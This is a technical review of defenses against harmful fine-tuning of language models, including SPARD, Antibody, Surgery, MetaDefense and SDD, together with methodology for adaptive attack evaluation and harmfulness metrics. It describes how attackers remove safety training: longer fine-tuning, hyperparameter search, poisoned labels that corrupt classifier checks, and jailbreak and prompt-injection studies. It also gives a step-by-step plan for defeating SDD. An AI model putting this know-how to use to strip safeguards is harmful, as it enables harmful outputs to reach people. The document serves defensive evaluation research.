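Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, set a limit $\tau$ on the safety loss instead of adding a safety gradient at every step. After each ordinary update, the program computes the loss on a safety example, a harmful question with a safe answer. If this loss $\ell$ is above $\tau$, the program moves the parameters against its gradient $g$ by

$$\frac{\ell-\tau}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g.$$

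If the loss were linear, this would bring it down to exactly $\tau$. Chen, Jiang and colleagues therefore claim that SPARD enforces the limit "up to the first order". According to the plain-language summary of *SPARD*, the system "mathematically corrects it back to a safe state".

The version they tested guarantees less, because it caps the multiplier of $g$ at the learning rate, $5\times10^{-5}$. Suppose the loss is 0.5 above the limit and the gradient has length 10. The full correction would need a multiplier of 0.005, a hundred times the cap, so the capped step removes only 1% of the excess. Whenever the cap applies, the correction is an ordinary training step on one safety example. Removing the cap lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 9.5% to 5.0%, but cut accuracy on the customer's mathematics task from 85.8% to 81.9%.

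SPARD also selects the safety examples to suit the customer's data. Each candidate $i$ gets a relevance score $q_i$, its highest cosine similarity to any of the customer's examples. The program then looks for a set $C$ that makes

$$\prod_{i\in C}q_i^{2\beta}\cdot\det(L_C)$$

large, where $L_C$ contains the similarities between the chosen examples and $\beta$ is 4. The product favors relevant examples and the determinant favors varied ones. For two examples with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1-s^2$, so a pair with similarity 0.9 scores 0.19 and a pair with similarity 0.1 scores 0.99. The final set is 3% of the size of the customer's dataset.

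In the main test, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on task data plus harmful examples equal to 10% of that data. Averaged over four sources of harmful data, 87.9% of answers were harmful after ordinary fine-tuning and 9.5% with SPARD. SPARD lowered task accuracy by one percentage point. The correction matters more than the selection, since the harmful rate rose only to 15.9% when the safety examples were chosen at random, but to 74.9% when the selected examples were merely mixed into ordinary training.

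These conditions favor the provider because its candidate examples came from the same four datasets as the attacks. In one of those datasets, every harmful instruction has both a harmful and a harmless answer, so the provider could have had a safe answer to the attacker's exact question.

### Giving harmful examples less weight: Antibody

*Antibody* uses the model's own safety training to judge which of the customer's examples to learn from. For each question $x$ and answer $y$, the program compares the probability of the customer's answer with that of a stock refusal $y_r$:

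$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)},\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/T}}.$$

The weight $w_i$ determines how much example $i$ contributes to the update, and $T$ controls how sharply the weights differ. A safety-trained model should assign a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer, so an example with a harmful answer gets a low score. In a batch of two examples with scores of 2 and −2 and $T=1$, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02.

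The claim that harmful examples have a minimal effect on the update holds only while the model still prefers to refuse. If the model starts to learn the harmful answers, those examples get more weight and it learns them faster. Antibody therefore prepares the model before any customer uses it. It applies a version of Booster's one-step penalty whose strength adapts during training, and adds training to keep refusals likely after a simulated harmful step.

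Nguyen, Le and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a mathematics task, with harmful examples making up 0% to 25% of the data. As that share grew, the rate of harmful answers rose from 2.1% to 27.9% with ordinary fine-tuning and from 1.0% to 1.3% with Antibody. Average task accuracy was 15.1% with Antibody, compared with 11.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and 16.2% for Booster.

Antibody did much worse when the customer's data consisted of general instructions. With 20% harmful data, 24.2% of answers were harmful, compared with 39.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. The weights may be less selective here because harmful requests look more like everyday instructions than like mathematics problems. Training in this test also made five times as many passes over the data, which may have contributed to the worse result.

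### Changing attention: Surgery

Surgery intervenes in the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on the others. Many heads direct a large share of attention to one token, usually the first, regardless of its meaning. Researchers call this an attention sink. For each head $h$, Liu, Lin and colleagues measure $\alpha_h$, the average attention that the other tokens give to the sink. They then compare harmful answers with refusals:

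$$d_h=\alpha_h(\text{harmful})-\alpha_h(\text{refusal}).$$

Surgery is based on the hypothesis that heads with a positive $d_h$ learn the harmful patterns. During fine-tuning, the method adds a penalty proportional to the average of $\max(0,d_h)$ over all heads, which pushes positive values down to zero or below.

The penalty clearly changes this statistic, since more than 96% of heads shifted toward negative values. The evidence that the statistic matters for safety is weaker. For one defense, raising the harmful share from 0% to 50% increased the number of positive heads only from 553 to 580. Liu, Lin and colleagues also disabled heads of each kind, but their description contradicts itself. They write in a heading that disabling positive heads reduces harmfulness, but report an increase in the text below it.

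Surgery's results are more convincing than its explanation. Liu, Lin and colleagues compared it with other methods by fully fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples of a mathematics task. One of these methods is Lisa, an older defense that alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety examples. The first four columns of figures show the percentage of harmful answers for each share of harmful examples in the training data, and the last two show accuracy on the task.

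| Method | 0% harmful | 5% | 10% | 20% | Accuracy at 0% | Accuracy at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.1 | 21.0 | 27.6 | 28.0 | 67.2 | 65.1 |
| Lisa | 11.3 | 13.0 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 69.4 | 69.1 |
| SafeGrad | 13.1 | 15.5 | 18.5 | 18.2 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| AsFT | 15.0 | 15.4 | 16.1 | 17.2 | 50.5 | 67.3 |
| SPARD | 12.4 | 19.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 67.9 | 67.4 |
| Surgery | 5.5 | 8.8 | 8.9 | 9.3 | 69.4 | 68.4 |

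Surgery has the lowest rate at every share of harmful data, but about half of its lead over ordinary fine-tuning at 20% already exists at 0%. Adding harmful data raised AsFT's rate by 2.2 points and Surgery's by 3.8, so AsFT resisted the attack better by that measure.

The ranking also depends on who runs the test. SafeGrad stayed below 5% in its own paper, but Chen, Jiang and colleagues, who used a stricter standard for harmful answers, measured 30.2% on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 71.8% on a three-billion-parameter Llama model. Lisa reached 44.5% in the SafeGrad experiments and 14.8% here. SPARD beats SafeGrad in its own paper but loses to it in this table. The models, judges and safety data differ, so a provider would have to repeat the comparison on its own model.

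### Checking before and during generation: MetaDefense

*MetaDefense* (Jiang and Pan, 2025) leaves the customer's training unchanged and checks questions and answers when the finished model is used. Before fine-tuning, the provider trains the model to classify questions and partial answers as "harmful" or "harmless". When a question arrives, the provider has the model classify it and refuses to answer if "harmful" is the more probable word. Otherwise the model starts to answer, and the provider repeats the check on the text so far. If the model gives "harmless" a probability of $p$, the next check comes after about $32p$ tokens, so an answer rated less likely to be harmless is checked again sooner.

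MetaDefense is claimed to make the service refuse harmful questions even when the customer disguises them in ways the safety training did not cover, such as role play. Other defenses often fail to do this. In tests on Llama-2-7B with 10% harmful data, Booster let through 3.5% of undisguised harmful questions and between 50% and 64% of disguised ones. MetaDefense let through 1.0% of undisguised questions and between 1.7% and 7.2% of disguised ones. Its accuracy on the customers' tasks was within about a point of the accuracy after ordinary safety training.

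For one task and one disguise, Jiang and Pan varied the share of harmful data from 0% to 30%, and at most 1.0% of the harmful questions succeeded. They also tried MetaDefense through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where an attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo with 10% harmful data succeeded 54% of the time without MetaDefense and 1.5% with it. Task accuracy was 91% in both cases.

The defense depends mainly on the check on the question. With only the checks during generation, 25.1% of undisguised harmful questions succeeded. The false alarm rate was at most 1.4%, but Jiang and Pan measured it on questions from the customers' tasks, such as mathematics problems. Harmless questions about dangerous topics, such as a worried parent's question about poisons, would be a harder test.

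Since the customer's data trains the same model that performs the checks, an attacker might corrupt the checks. Jiang and Pan tested this with an adaptive attack that labeled the questions and answers in the harmful training examples as harmless. On Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, at most 0.2% of harmful questions succeeded, and task accuracy hardly changed. This is encouraging, but it covers only one form of false label on one model. A provider could avoid the problem by running the checks on a separate model that isn't trained on the customer's data. Such a classifier did about as well in the same experiments, but doubled the memory needed.

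An attacker who controls only the data can vary the share of harmful examples, their subject and style, the ordinary task that accompanies them, and whether they look harmful. The papers mostly vary the share, the number of examples and the task. In the tests of SafeGrad, SPARD, Antibody and Surgery, the provider's safety data and the attacker's examples came from the same collections. An attacker whose data differs more from the provider's would better test methods that depend on the two being similar.

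### When the weights leave the provider

These guarantees no longer hold once someone else has the weights. MetaDefense's protection can disappear without further training, because whoever runs the model can leave out the checks, and the method doesn't stop the underlying model from learning harmful answers. A model customized with SafeGrad, AsFT, SPARD or Surgery may keep refusing until someone retrains it without the correction or penalty.

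Antibody leaves some protection in the weights because its first stage comes before the customer's training. Nguyen, Le and colleagues measured part of this effect by combining their version of Booster's penalty with ordinary fine-tuning on data that was 20% harmful. The rate of harmful answers was 13.0%, compared with 23.9% with no defense and 1.2% with the full method. An attacker with the weights could use a larger share of harmful data.

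## What makes an evaluation adaptive

Most of the results so far come from attacks that the defense's own designers chose. How much such a result says about a real attacker depends on how they chose the attack:

- In a static test, researchers run a standard attack with fixed settings, whatever the defense. SDD's main test was static, with 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples and a benchmark from 2023.
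- In a stronger-budget test, they keep the same kind of attack but allow more data, more training or a search for better settings.
- In a defense-aware test, they study how the defense works and design an attack to defeat it. Against SDD, this could mean protecting the model's general ability during the attack.

A test is adaptive in the strict sense only if the attacker designs the attack after the defense is complete, using knowledge of it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) give this definition in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and limit the attack only by the threat model, which is the defender's stated assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and powers. If the defender then changes the defense, the test needs a new attack that accounts for the change.

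If a defender claims that no fine-tuning attack will work, one successful attack disproves the claim, even if the attacker knew nothing about the defense. A failed attack is much weaker evidence for the claim, because a different attack might have worked. Zloczower and colleagues rely on this asymmetry by deliberately varying only the length of training, so nobody can attribute a defense's failure to an attack tailored to it.

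### Lessons from image classifiers

The case for adaptive testing comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The attacker may typically change each pixel by at most 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and usually finds the change by following the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them worked by making this gradient useless. One of these, thermometer encoding, turned each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction. The designers wrote their own attack for this encoding, and the classifier still got 50% of the altered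 images right. Accuracy fell to 0% when Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's jumps with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient, which showed that the designers' attack had missed adversarial images that already existed.

The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, which trains a classifier on altered images. This raised accuracy under their own attack to 80%, but the new attack cut it to 30%. Adversarial training alone did better, at about 50%. The combined version had been trained against the weaker attack and did not resist the stronger one. Defenses such as TAR and PATCHER, which simulate fine-tuning attacks during training, face the same risk. Overall, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defenses completely and one partly, while keeping to each paper's own threat model.

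Researchers responded with more adaptive tests. The share of new defenses that included one rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen defenses they examined. Many designers had tested their defense with an attack that beat an earlier one, without adapting the attack to their own. The tools for a better attack already existed, and the successful attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. But no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defenses, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

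Some checks are simple enough to apply to any defense. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends plotting an attack's success rate against its number of steps and adding steps until the curve levels off. If doubling the number of steps raises the success rate, the test was too short. The paper notes that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, and that some defenses took a million steps to break.

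Another of their checks is that an attack with many steps should do at least as well as an attack with one. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) applied this check to Sabre, an image defense whose original evaluation had reported higher accuracy after 100 attack steps than after one, a warning sign that the longer attack wasn't working properly. Fixing one line of code was enough to break the defense. But Carlini and colleagues caution that a useless defense could pass every check on their list.

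Adversarial training has held up better than most defenses, but its protection is limited. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't carry over to other threat models.

### From changed inputs to changed weights

Language-model researchers later repeated many of these mistakes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse, and a prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model processes, such as an email. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks fitted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

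The attacks used known methods, including automated search, reinforcement learning and a contest with more than 500 human participants, but the attackers put more effort into fitting them to the defense. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defense robust and can at most show that the testers' best attempts to break it failed.

An attacker who alters an image changes the model's input, whereas harmful fine-tuning changes the model itself. In both cases, the defender chooses a defense first, and the attacker can study it before choosing an attack. An altered image must still look much like the original, which limits how much each pixel can change. Someone who retrains an open-weight model has more freedom, because they can change the weights by any amount as long as the model still works.

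Some fine-tuning defenses also resemble the image defenses that hid the gradient. Booster and BECON flatten the harmful loss near the released weights, but harmful versions of the model remain further away, and an attacker might reach them with larger steps or a different loss.

Delaying an attacker matters more for fine-tuning defenses than for image defenses. Athalye and colleagues argue that an image defense is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. A fine-tuning defense can reasonably aim to raise the attacker's costs, but it would have to raise them a lot. The 2023 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents, so a hundredfold increase would still leave it under $20.

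### Requirements for testing a fine-tuning defense

The same attack should also be run on an **undefended control**, a model without the defense. Carlini and colleagues recommend this because it shows whether the attack works at all. It also shows whether a self-destruction defense caused a loss of ability. Both models need the same data, training budget and opportunity to search for good settings.

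An adaptive evaluation repeats the attack with several random seeds. The seed determines random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, and can determine whether an attack succeeds. In one set of RepNoise experiments by Rosati and colleagues, the defense withstood three passes over the attack data with one seed but failed after a single pass with another, at the same learning rate. An average would hide this difference, and an attacker can try several seeds and keep the best model, so researchers should also report the attacker's best result.

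An adaptive evaluation searches over training settings, because a defense can change which learning rate works best, and settings that suit an ordinary model may make a weak attack on a defended one. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack, using a program that chose new settings based on earlier results. They kept the most harmful model that stayed within their limit on lost ability, measured with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The highest of 40 noisy scores will be somewhat too high for any model, which is another reason to give the control the same search.

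**Curves over the attack budget.** Extra steps can hurt an attacker facing a self-destruction defense, contrary to what the advice to keep doubling the number of steps assumes. A model might be harmful and capable after 300 steps but ruined after 3,000, and the attacker would keep the earlier version. Researchers therefore need to measure the model at many points during the attack. Even these measurements can underestimate short attacks. Zloczower and colleagues note that their early measurements fall in a warm-up period, when the learning rate is still rising toward its peak. Someone planning a short attack would choose a schedule to suit it.

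Carlini and colleagues warn that running many nearly identical attacks adds little, and that testing a defense against the same attack used to train it tends to overstate its robustness. Five attacks that all use BeaverTails and the same loss test little more than one would, especially if the defender also trained on BeaverTails. A better set would include harmful data from other sources, mixtures of harmful and ordinary data, and different losses.

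Averaging over these attacks can also understate the danger. Carlini and colleagues count an image as broken if any of the attacks breaks it. Similarly, someone who fine-tunes three copies of a model can ask all three every question. If each copy answers a different 30% of the harmful questions, the average is 30%, but the attacker gets answers to 90%.

An adaptive evaluation measures harmfulness and ability on the same model after the same attack, because the attacker needs both at once. When Hossain and colleagues searched without limiting how much ability the model could lose, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Guessing would score about 10%. Such a model could look very dangerous in a table that reported only harmfulness.

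*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public documents that leading developers of open-weight models had thoroughly evaluated what their models could do after someone removed the safeguards.

### How to measure harmfulness

The tests in this field mostly use one of three measures. Two of them appeared in SDD's tests: the mean harm score, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate, the share of answers that score 5. (In many other papers, the rate is the share of answers that a classifier labels harmful.) StrongREJECT instead measures how much useful help an answer gives. In one version, a judge decides whether the model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. With $r=1$ for a refusal and $r=0$ otherwise, and ratings $s$ and $c$, the score is

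$$(1-r)\cdot\frac{(s-1)+(c-1)}{8}.$$

Another version uses a small model trained to predict these scores. It assigns a probability $p_g$ to each grade $g$ from 1 to 5 and returns

$$\sum_{g=1}^{5}p_g\cdot\frac{g-1}{4}.$$

If it considers grades 4 and 5 equally likely and rules out the rest, the answer scores 0.875.

These measures can rank the same models differently. The table shows three imaginary models that have each answered ten harmful questions. Model B's answers are all vague but somewhat harmful, with ratings of 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness.

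| Model | Answers | Share not refused | Harmfulness rate | Mean harm score | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nine refusals, one complete harmful answer | 10% | 10% | 1.4 | 0.10 |
| B | Ten vague, somewhat harmful answers | 100% | 0% | 3.0 | 0.38 |
| C | Ten strings of repeated words | 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 0.00 |

A is worse than B by harmfulness rate, but B is much worse than A by mean harm score and StrongREJECT. Someone who needs one set of complete instructions would get more from A, while someone who wants a large amount of abusive text might prefer B. SDD's results contain a similar reversal. Before any attack, the original chat model had a lower mean harm score than the SDD version but a slightly higher harmfulness rate.

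Model C is useless, but a judge that only looks for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" would count all ten of its answers as successful attacks. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) reports that earlier evaluation methods greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked compared with human judgments, partly because jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training tended to make the model less capable.

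StrongREJECT gives C a score of zero, but fluent nonsense is harder to catch. An answer can be specific and convincing without being correct, and the formula doesn't measure whether the instructions would work. This may be why some of the badly degraded models in Hossain and colleagues' search still scored as very harmful. A lower score can also reflect less ability rather than more safety. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the eight-billion-parameter version, although their refusal rates were almost the same, at 12% and 10%. The small model scored lower because its answers were worse.

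The choice of judge also affects the score. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six methods that used the same judge model and found large differences in how well they agreed with human labels. Methods that split the judgment into parts, such as StrongREJECT, did better than methods that asked for a single verdict. After malicious attacks on an undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct model, Hossain and colleagues measured an average score of 0.85 with one version of StrongREJECT and 0.76 with the other. A score therefore means little unless researchers name the judge. They should also read some of the answers themselves, as Hossain and colleagues did for ten answers per model from a selection of models, noting which were refusals and which were incoherent.

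### How to write a testable claim

Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim about a defense is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Athalye and colleagues give an example of a complete claim, that an image classifier keeps 90% accuracy when an attacker with full access to it changes each pixel by at most 0.031. This specifies a property (accuracy), a class of attacker (someone with full access), a budget (the allowed change) and a threshold (90%). By contrast, Tamirisa and colleagues describe TAR as the first method to be robust "under the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider". That wording is properly cautious, but a reader has to reconstruct the class of attacker and the budget from the experiments.

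For a fine-tuning defense, let $H$ be harmfulness on new questions, $C$ general ability and $\theta_D$ the defended model. The defender chooses a class of attacks $\mathcal A$, a budget $B$, and thresholds $h$ and $k$. The claim is then that every attack $a$ in $\mathcal A$ that costs no more than $B$ gives

$$H(a(\theta_D))<h\quad\text{or}\quad C(a(\theta_D))<k.$$

In other words, nobody within the budget can produce a model that is both harmful and capable.

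Chen and colleagues claim that any attempt at harmful fine-tuning will make an SDD model fail at every instruction. Taken literally, this is false, because a single tiny training step counts as an attempt but barely changes the model. It is also false if the budget is unlimited, because an attacker with enough data and computing power could retrain the model from scratch. The table restates the claim so that a test could refute it.

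| Part of the claim | Chen and colleagues' version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The attacked model cannot follow any instruction | The attacked model is not both harmful and capable |
| Attacker | Has the weights and can use any data and any loss | The same |
| Budget | Not stated | 10,000 harmful examples, three passes over the data, 40 trials of different settings |
| Threshold | Not stated | StrongREJECT score of 0.2; 90% of the released model's MMLU score |

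The numbers are only suggestions. Ten thousand examples is about the size of the largest attack Chen and colleagues seem to have tried, and the ability threshold follows Hossain and colleagues. The harmfulness threshold is harder to justify, and a stricter defender would set it at the original chat model's score before any attack.

This version covers safety but not self-destruction, because a model that never learned harmful answers would also satisfy it. The claim that SDD makes the model destroy itself needs a second condition. Whenever training lowers the harmful loss on the attacker's own examples to some level $\ell$, the SDD model's ability must be below $k$, while an undefended model at the same loss stays above $k$. The condition uses loss on the attacker's examples because a ruined model may score as harmless on new questions.

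Testing both parts of the claim would require at least the following:

1. Attack the SDD model and the undefended model in the same way, and measure harmfulness, harmful loss and ability throughout.
2. Continue well past 100 examples, and check whether any intermediate version is both harmful and capable.
3. Search over learning rates and training methods, including LoRA and full fine-tuning, with several seeds.
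4. Use harmful data from several sources, and losses other than the usual one.
5. Design an attack around SDD's mechanism, for example by including ordinary questions and answers to preserve the model's ability.

A successful attack counts against a defense's claim only if it stays within the defense's stated threat model, a rule Carlini and colleagues set for anyone testing a defense. Editing the weights directly to remove refusals therefore doesn't refute a claim about fine-tuning, and an attack with full control of the weights doesn't refute Vaccine's claim, which covers only fine-tuning services. Chen and colleagues allow the attacker any data and any loss, so almost every fine-tuning attack is a fair test of SDD. The easiest to run is a longer version of the attack they already used.

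## What happens when the attacker trains for longer

In the main independent test of SDD, Zloczower and colleagues attacked it and five other defenses for longer than most of the original tests had. Every defended model ended up more harmful than it was at release. They had predicted this because all fifteen defenses they surveyed, twelve of them published since 2025, prepare the model for an attacker who is limited in some way.

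### Four loss templates

Zloczower and colleagues reduce the fifteen defenses to four formulas, which they call loss templates. All four build on an alignment loss, $\mathcal L_{\text{align}}=\mathcal L_s+\mathcal L_c$, where $\mathcal L_s$ is low when the model refuses harmful requests and $\mathcal L_c$ is capability loss.

| Template | Objective | What the defender prepares for | Defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
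| Robust basin | $\lambda\mathcal L_c(\theta)+\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal L_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)$ | Changes to weights or activations within a set $\Delta$ | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, flat unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| Information removal | $\mathcal L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta)-\beta\mathcal L_h(\theta)$ | An attacker who builds on the activations present at release | RepNoise, KT-IPA |
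| Look-ahead | $\mathcal L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta')$ | A simulated attack that turns $\theta$ into $\theta'$ | Booster, Antibody, MLAC, TAR, CTRAP, KT-IPA |
| Coupling trap | $\mathcal L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\mathcal L_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$ | Harmful training that also damages ordinary abilities | SEAM, SDD |

$R_{\text{purge}}$ is low when the activations on harmful inputs contain little that an attacker could use. $\mathcal L_{\text{couple}}$ is low when learning harmful answers makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. The 2025 method KT-IPA combines two templates by first mapping the activations on harmful inputs to random vectors and then training the model against simulated attacks.

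The look-ahead template can produce either kind of defense, depending on which outcome the defender chooses $R$ to favor after the simulated attack. Booster is an anchoring defense because its $R$ penalizes progress on harmful answers, while CTRAP is a self-destruction defense because its $R$ is low when the attacked model has collapsed.

Some defenses fit the template only loosely. LoX involves no training, so it has no objective to minimize. Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote under the robust basin but also discuss it as a look-ahead defense. SDD's loss has no separate coupling term, and Chen and colleagues instead hope the data will create the coupling.

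### Why the protection might run out

The attacker minimizes only the harmful loss, with none of the defender's terms, and so can eventually move the weights outside $\Delta$, build new activations, or train for longer than the simulated attack. Against SEAM, the attacker can reach weights where the harmful and ordinary gradients no longer oppose each other. Zloczower and colleagues therefore expected resistance to fade as an attack continued.

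This argument shows that the defenses have no guarantee against longer training, but not that they must fail within the amount of training an attacker can practically do. The prediction is also less clear for self-destruction defenses, because the damage may remain after the link that caused it is gone. Longer training could then leave the attacker worse off. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, for example, 50 passes of repair training did not restore a collapsed SEAM model.

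A defender can also train for longer, as PATCHER does by rehearsing attacks of 300 steps, but the attacker chooses how long to train after the defender has finished and needs less computation for each extra step. PATCHER simulates 15 attacks, so making the rehearsed attack one step longer adds 15 steps to the defender's work, while an attacker runs only one. A defender can also give the rehearsed attack more weight, but *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* reports that raising that weight above one half made training unstable and damaged the model's general language ability.

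### The attack

Zloczower and colleagues used four chat models: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-beta. They defended separate copies of each model with SDD, CTRAP, Vaccine, VAA, Booster and flat unlearning, and kept an undefended copy as a control. They then fine-tuned every copy with LoRA on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails for three passes, or 3,375 steps of eight examples each. They repeated the attack at peak learning rates of $10^{-5}$, $3\times10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$, for a total of 84 runs, 72 of them on defended models.

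They measured each model at 21 points during the attack, most of them early on. For harmfulness, they averaged the StrongREJECT scores of the model's answers to 1,000 new questions from BeaverTails. For ability, they averaged its accuracy on four multiple-choice tests totaling 600 questions: MMLU, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), HellaSwag (everyday situations) and ARC-Easy (school science). With so few questions, each ability score has a standard error of about two percentage points, so small changes mean little.

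The attack was long but otherwise simple, and it favored the defenders in several ways. Its training data included no ordinary examples to preserve the model's abilities. Zloczower and colleagues tried three learning rates but didn't tune any other settings. Some of the data used to build the defenses also came from BeaverTails, although they kept it separate from the attack data. A defense that fails under these conditions would probably do no better against an attack designed to defeat it.

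### Harmfulness rose in every defended run

In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end of the attack than at release. The StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. The average is more informative than the count of 72, because the count includes increases as small as 0.022, which don't matter much to an attacker.

The clearest result is for Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, where the six defended models ended with scores between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model ended at 0.528. The defenses therefore made almost no difference to harmfulness by the end of training, although a score of about 0.5 may look like a half-successful attack.

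Each run used a single random seed, so the small differences among these six models cannot show which defense is best. But chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, because harmfulness rose on all four models and with all six defenses.

Sometimes the attack also increased the model's ability. On Llama-2 at the highest learning rate, the Vaccine model's harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and its ability from 45.1% to 53.7%. Vaccine may have suppressed some ability that further training brought back. The result shows that Vaccine doesn't protect open weights, though its designers had not claimed that it did.

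### Whether SDD models destroyed themselves

Zloczower and colleagues plot SDD's harmfulness and ability on each model but give no separate numbers for it in their text. Their general results show that harmfulness rose by at least 0.022 in all 12 SDD runs, and that on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the SDD model's harmfulness ended between 0.515 and 0.527.

The Llama-3.1 result is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' prediction that an attacked SDD model will be unable to fulfil any instruction. A model that could not follow instructions would mostly produce nonsense or irrelevant text and have an average StrongREJECT score close to zero. The Llama-3.1 model instead scored within 0.013 of the undefended one on questions it had not seen in training, so its answers must have been about as useful to an attacker.

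The harmfulness score rules out the complete collapse that Chen and colleagues predicted. The SDD model could still have lost some of its general ability, because a model can write useful harmful answers while doing worse on exams.

This result also doesn't directly contradict Chen and colleagues' own finding that an attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat lowered its MMLU score from 47.0% to 29.3%. For the SDD version of that model, we know from the text of the longer study only that harmfulness rose. SDD may cause Llama 2 to collapse under some attacks, but that would be a much narrower claim than the original.

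The SDD settings might also matter. Zloczower and colleagues used Chen and colleagues' published code but chose their own settings, aiming for low harmfulness and high ability. They don't report whether their SDD models collapse under the original short attack, so the new settings might have weakened the defense.

A second independent test makes this explanation less likely. Hossain and colleagues applied SDD to three models using the original paper's default settings. For each attack, they searched for the most harmful result among attacked models that had lost at most a tenth of their MMLU-Pro score. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, SDD's average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's. The undefended Llama model averaged 0.85, so the SDD version must have averaged at least 0.81.

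These attacks differed in type as well as length, so they don't show the effect of longer training alone. But the tests measured harmfulness and ability together, and the attackers obtained SDD models that were both harmful and capable, which is the outcome SDD is supposed to prevent.

### Attacks that cost the model ability

In several runs, the model either became less capable as it became more harmful, or stayed safe but was much less capable from the start. The table shows results at the highest learning rate.

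| Defense and model | Harmfulness at release | Harmfulness at end | Ability at release | Ability at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.028 | 0.521 | 57.4% | 50.1% |
| VAA, Qwen3 | not stated | 0.241 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| VAA, Zephyr | at most 0.069 | at most 0.069 | 42.5% | 37.8% |

CTRAP, the other self-destruction defense in the study, is meant to make an attacked model collapse into repeating one word. A model that had collapsed in this way would have a harmfulness score near zero. The attacked Zephyr model scored 0.521, so it had not.

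CTRAP did leave the attacker with a weaker model. After the attack, the model kept 87% of the ability it had at release, slightly below the 90% that Hossain and colleagues require of a successful attack. A version from earlier in the attack might have met that threshold. But CTRAP also made the model weaker for everyone else. The undefended Zephyr model's ability was 66.4% at release, so the defense had already lowered ability by about nine points before the attack lowered it by another seven.

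The most severe loss of ability happened with VAA, an anchoring defense not designed to destroy the model. Qwen3's ability fell to 25.5% at the highest learning rate, about what guessing would give. Zloczower and colleagues single out VAA because Qwen3 lost ability with it at all three rates, which suggests that the defense contributed to the loss.

This wouldn't necessarily stop an attacker, who can keep any version of the model saved during training. The VAA model's harmfulness peaked at 0.363 before falling to 0.241. The paper gives no figure for how much ability the model still had at that peak, so it is unclear whether that version would have been useful to an attacker.

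VAA on Zephyr was the only case in which harmfulness stayed low, never rising above 0.069 at any learning rate. But even before the attack, this model's ability was 24 points below the undefended model's, so it fails the stability condition that Rosati and colleagues set for immunization. Harmfulness may have stayed low because VAA preserved the refusals or because the weakened model was bad at answering. Zloczower and colleagues also note that the attack was limited to three passes and that a longer one might succeed.

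VAA's results differed greatly between the two models, which shows that the outcome can depend on the starting model. Chen, Han and colleagues designed VAA around the examples that a model forgets during a trial attack with 10% harmful data. Zloczower and colleagues used only harmful data, so their attack differed from the trial in its data as well as its length. That could help explain the difference between models, although they didn't test this.

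### Longer training or more data

In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass over the data. Each step in that pass used eight new examples, so the attacker had used 800 different examples after 100 steps and all 9,000 after 1,125. Only the second and third passes repeated examples. Because the amount of training and the amount of data grew together during the first pass, the study can't show how much each contributed to the early rise.

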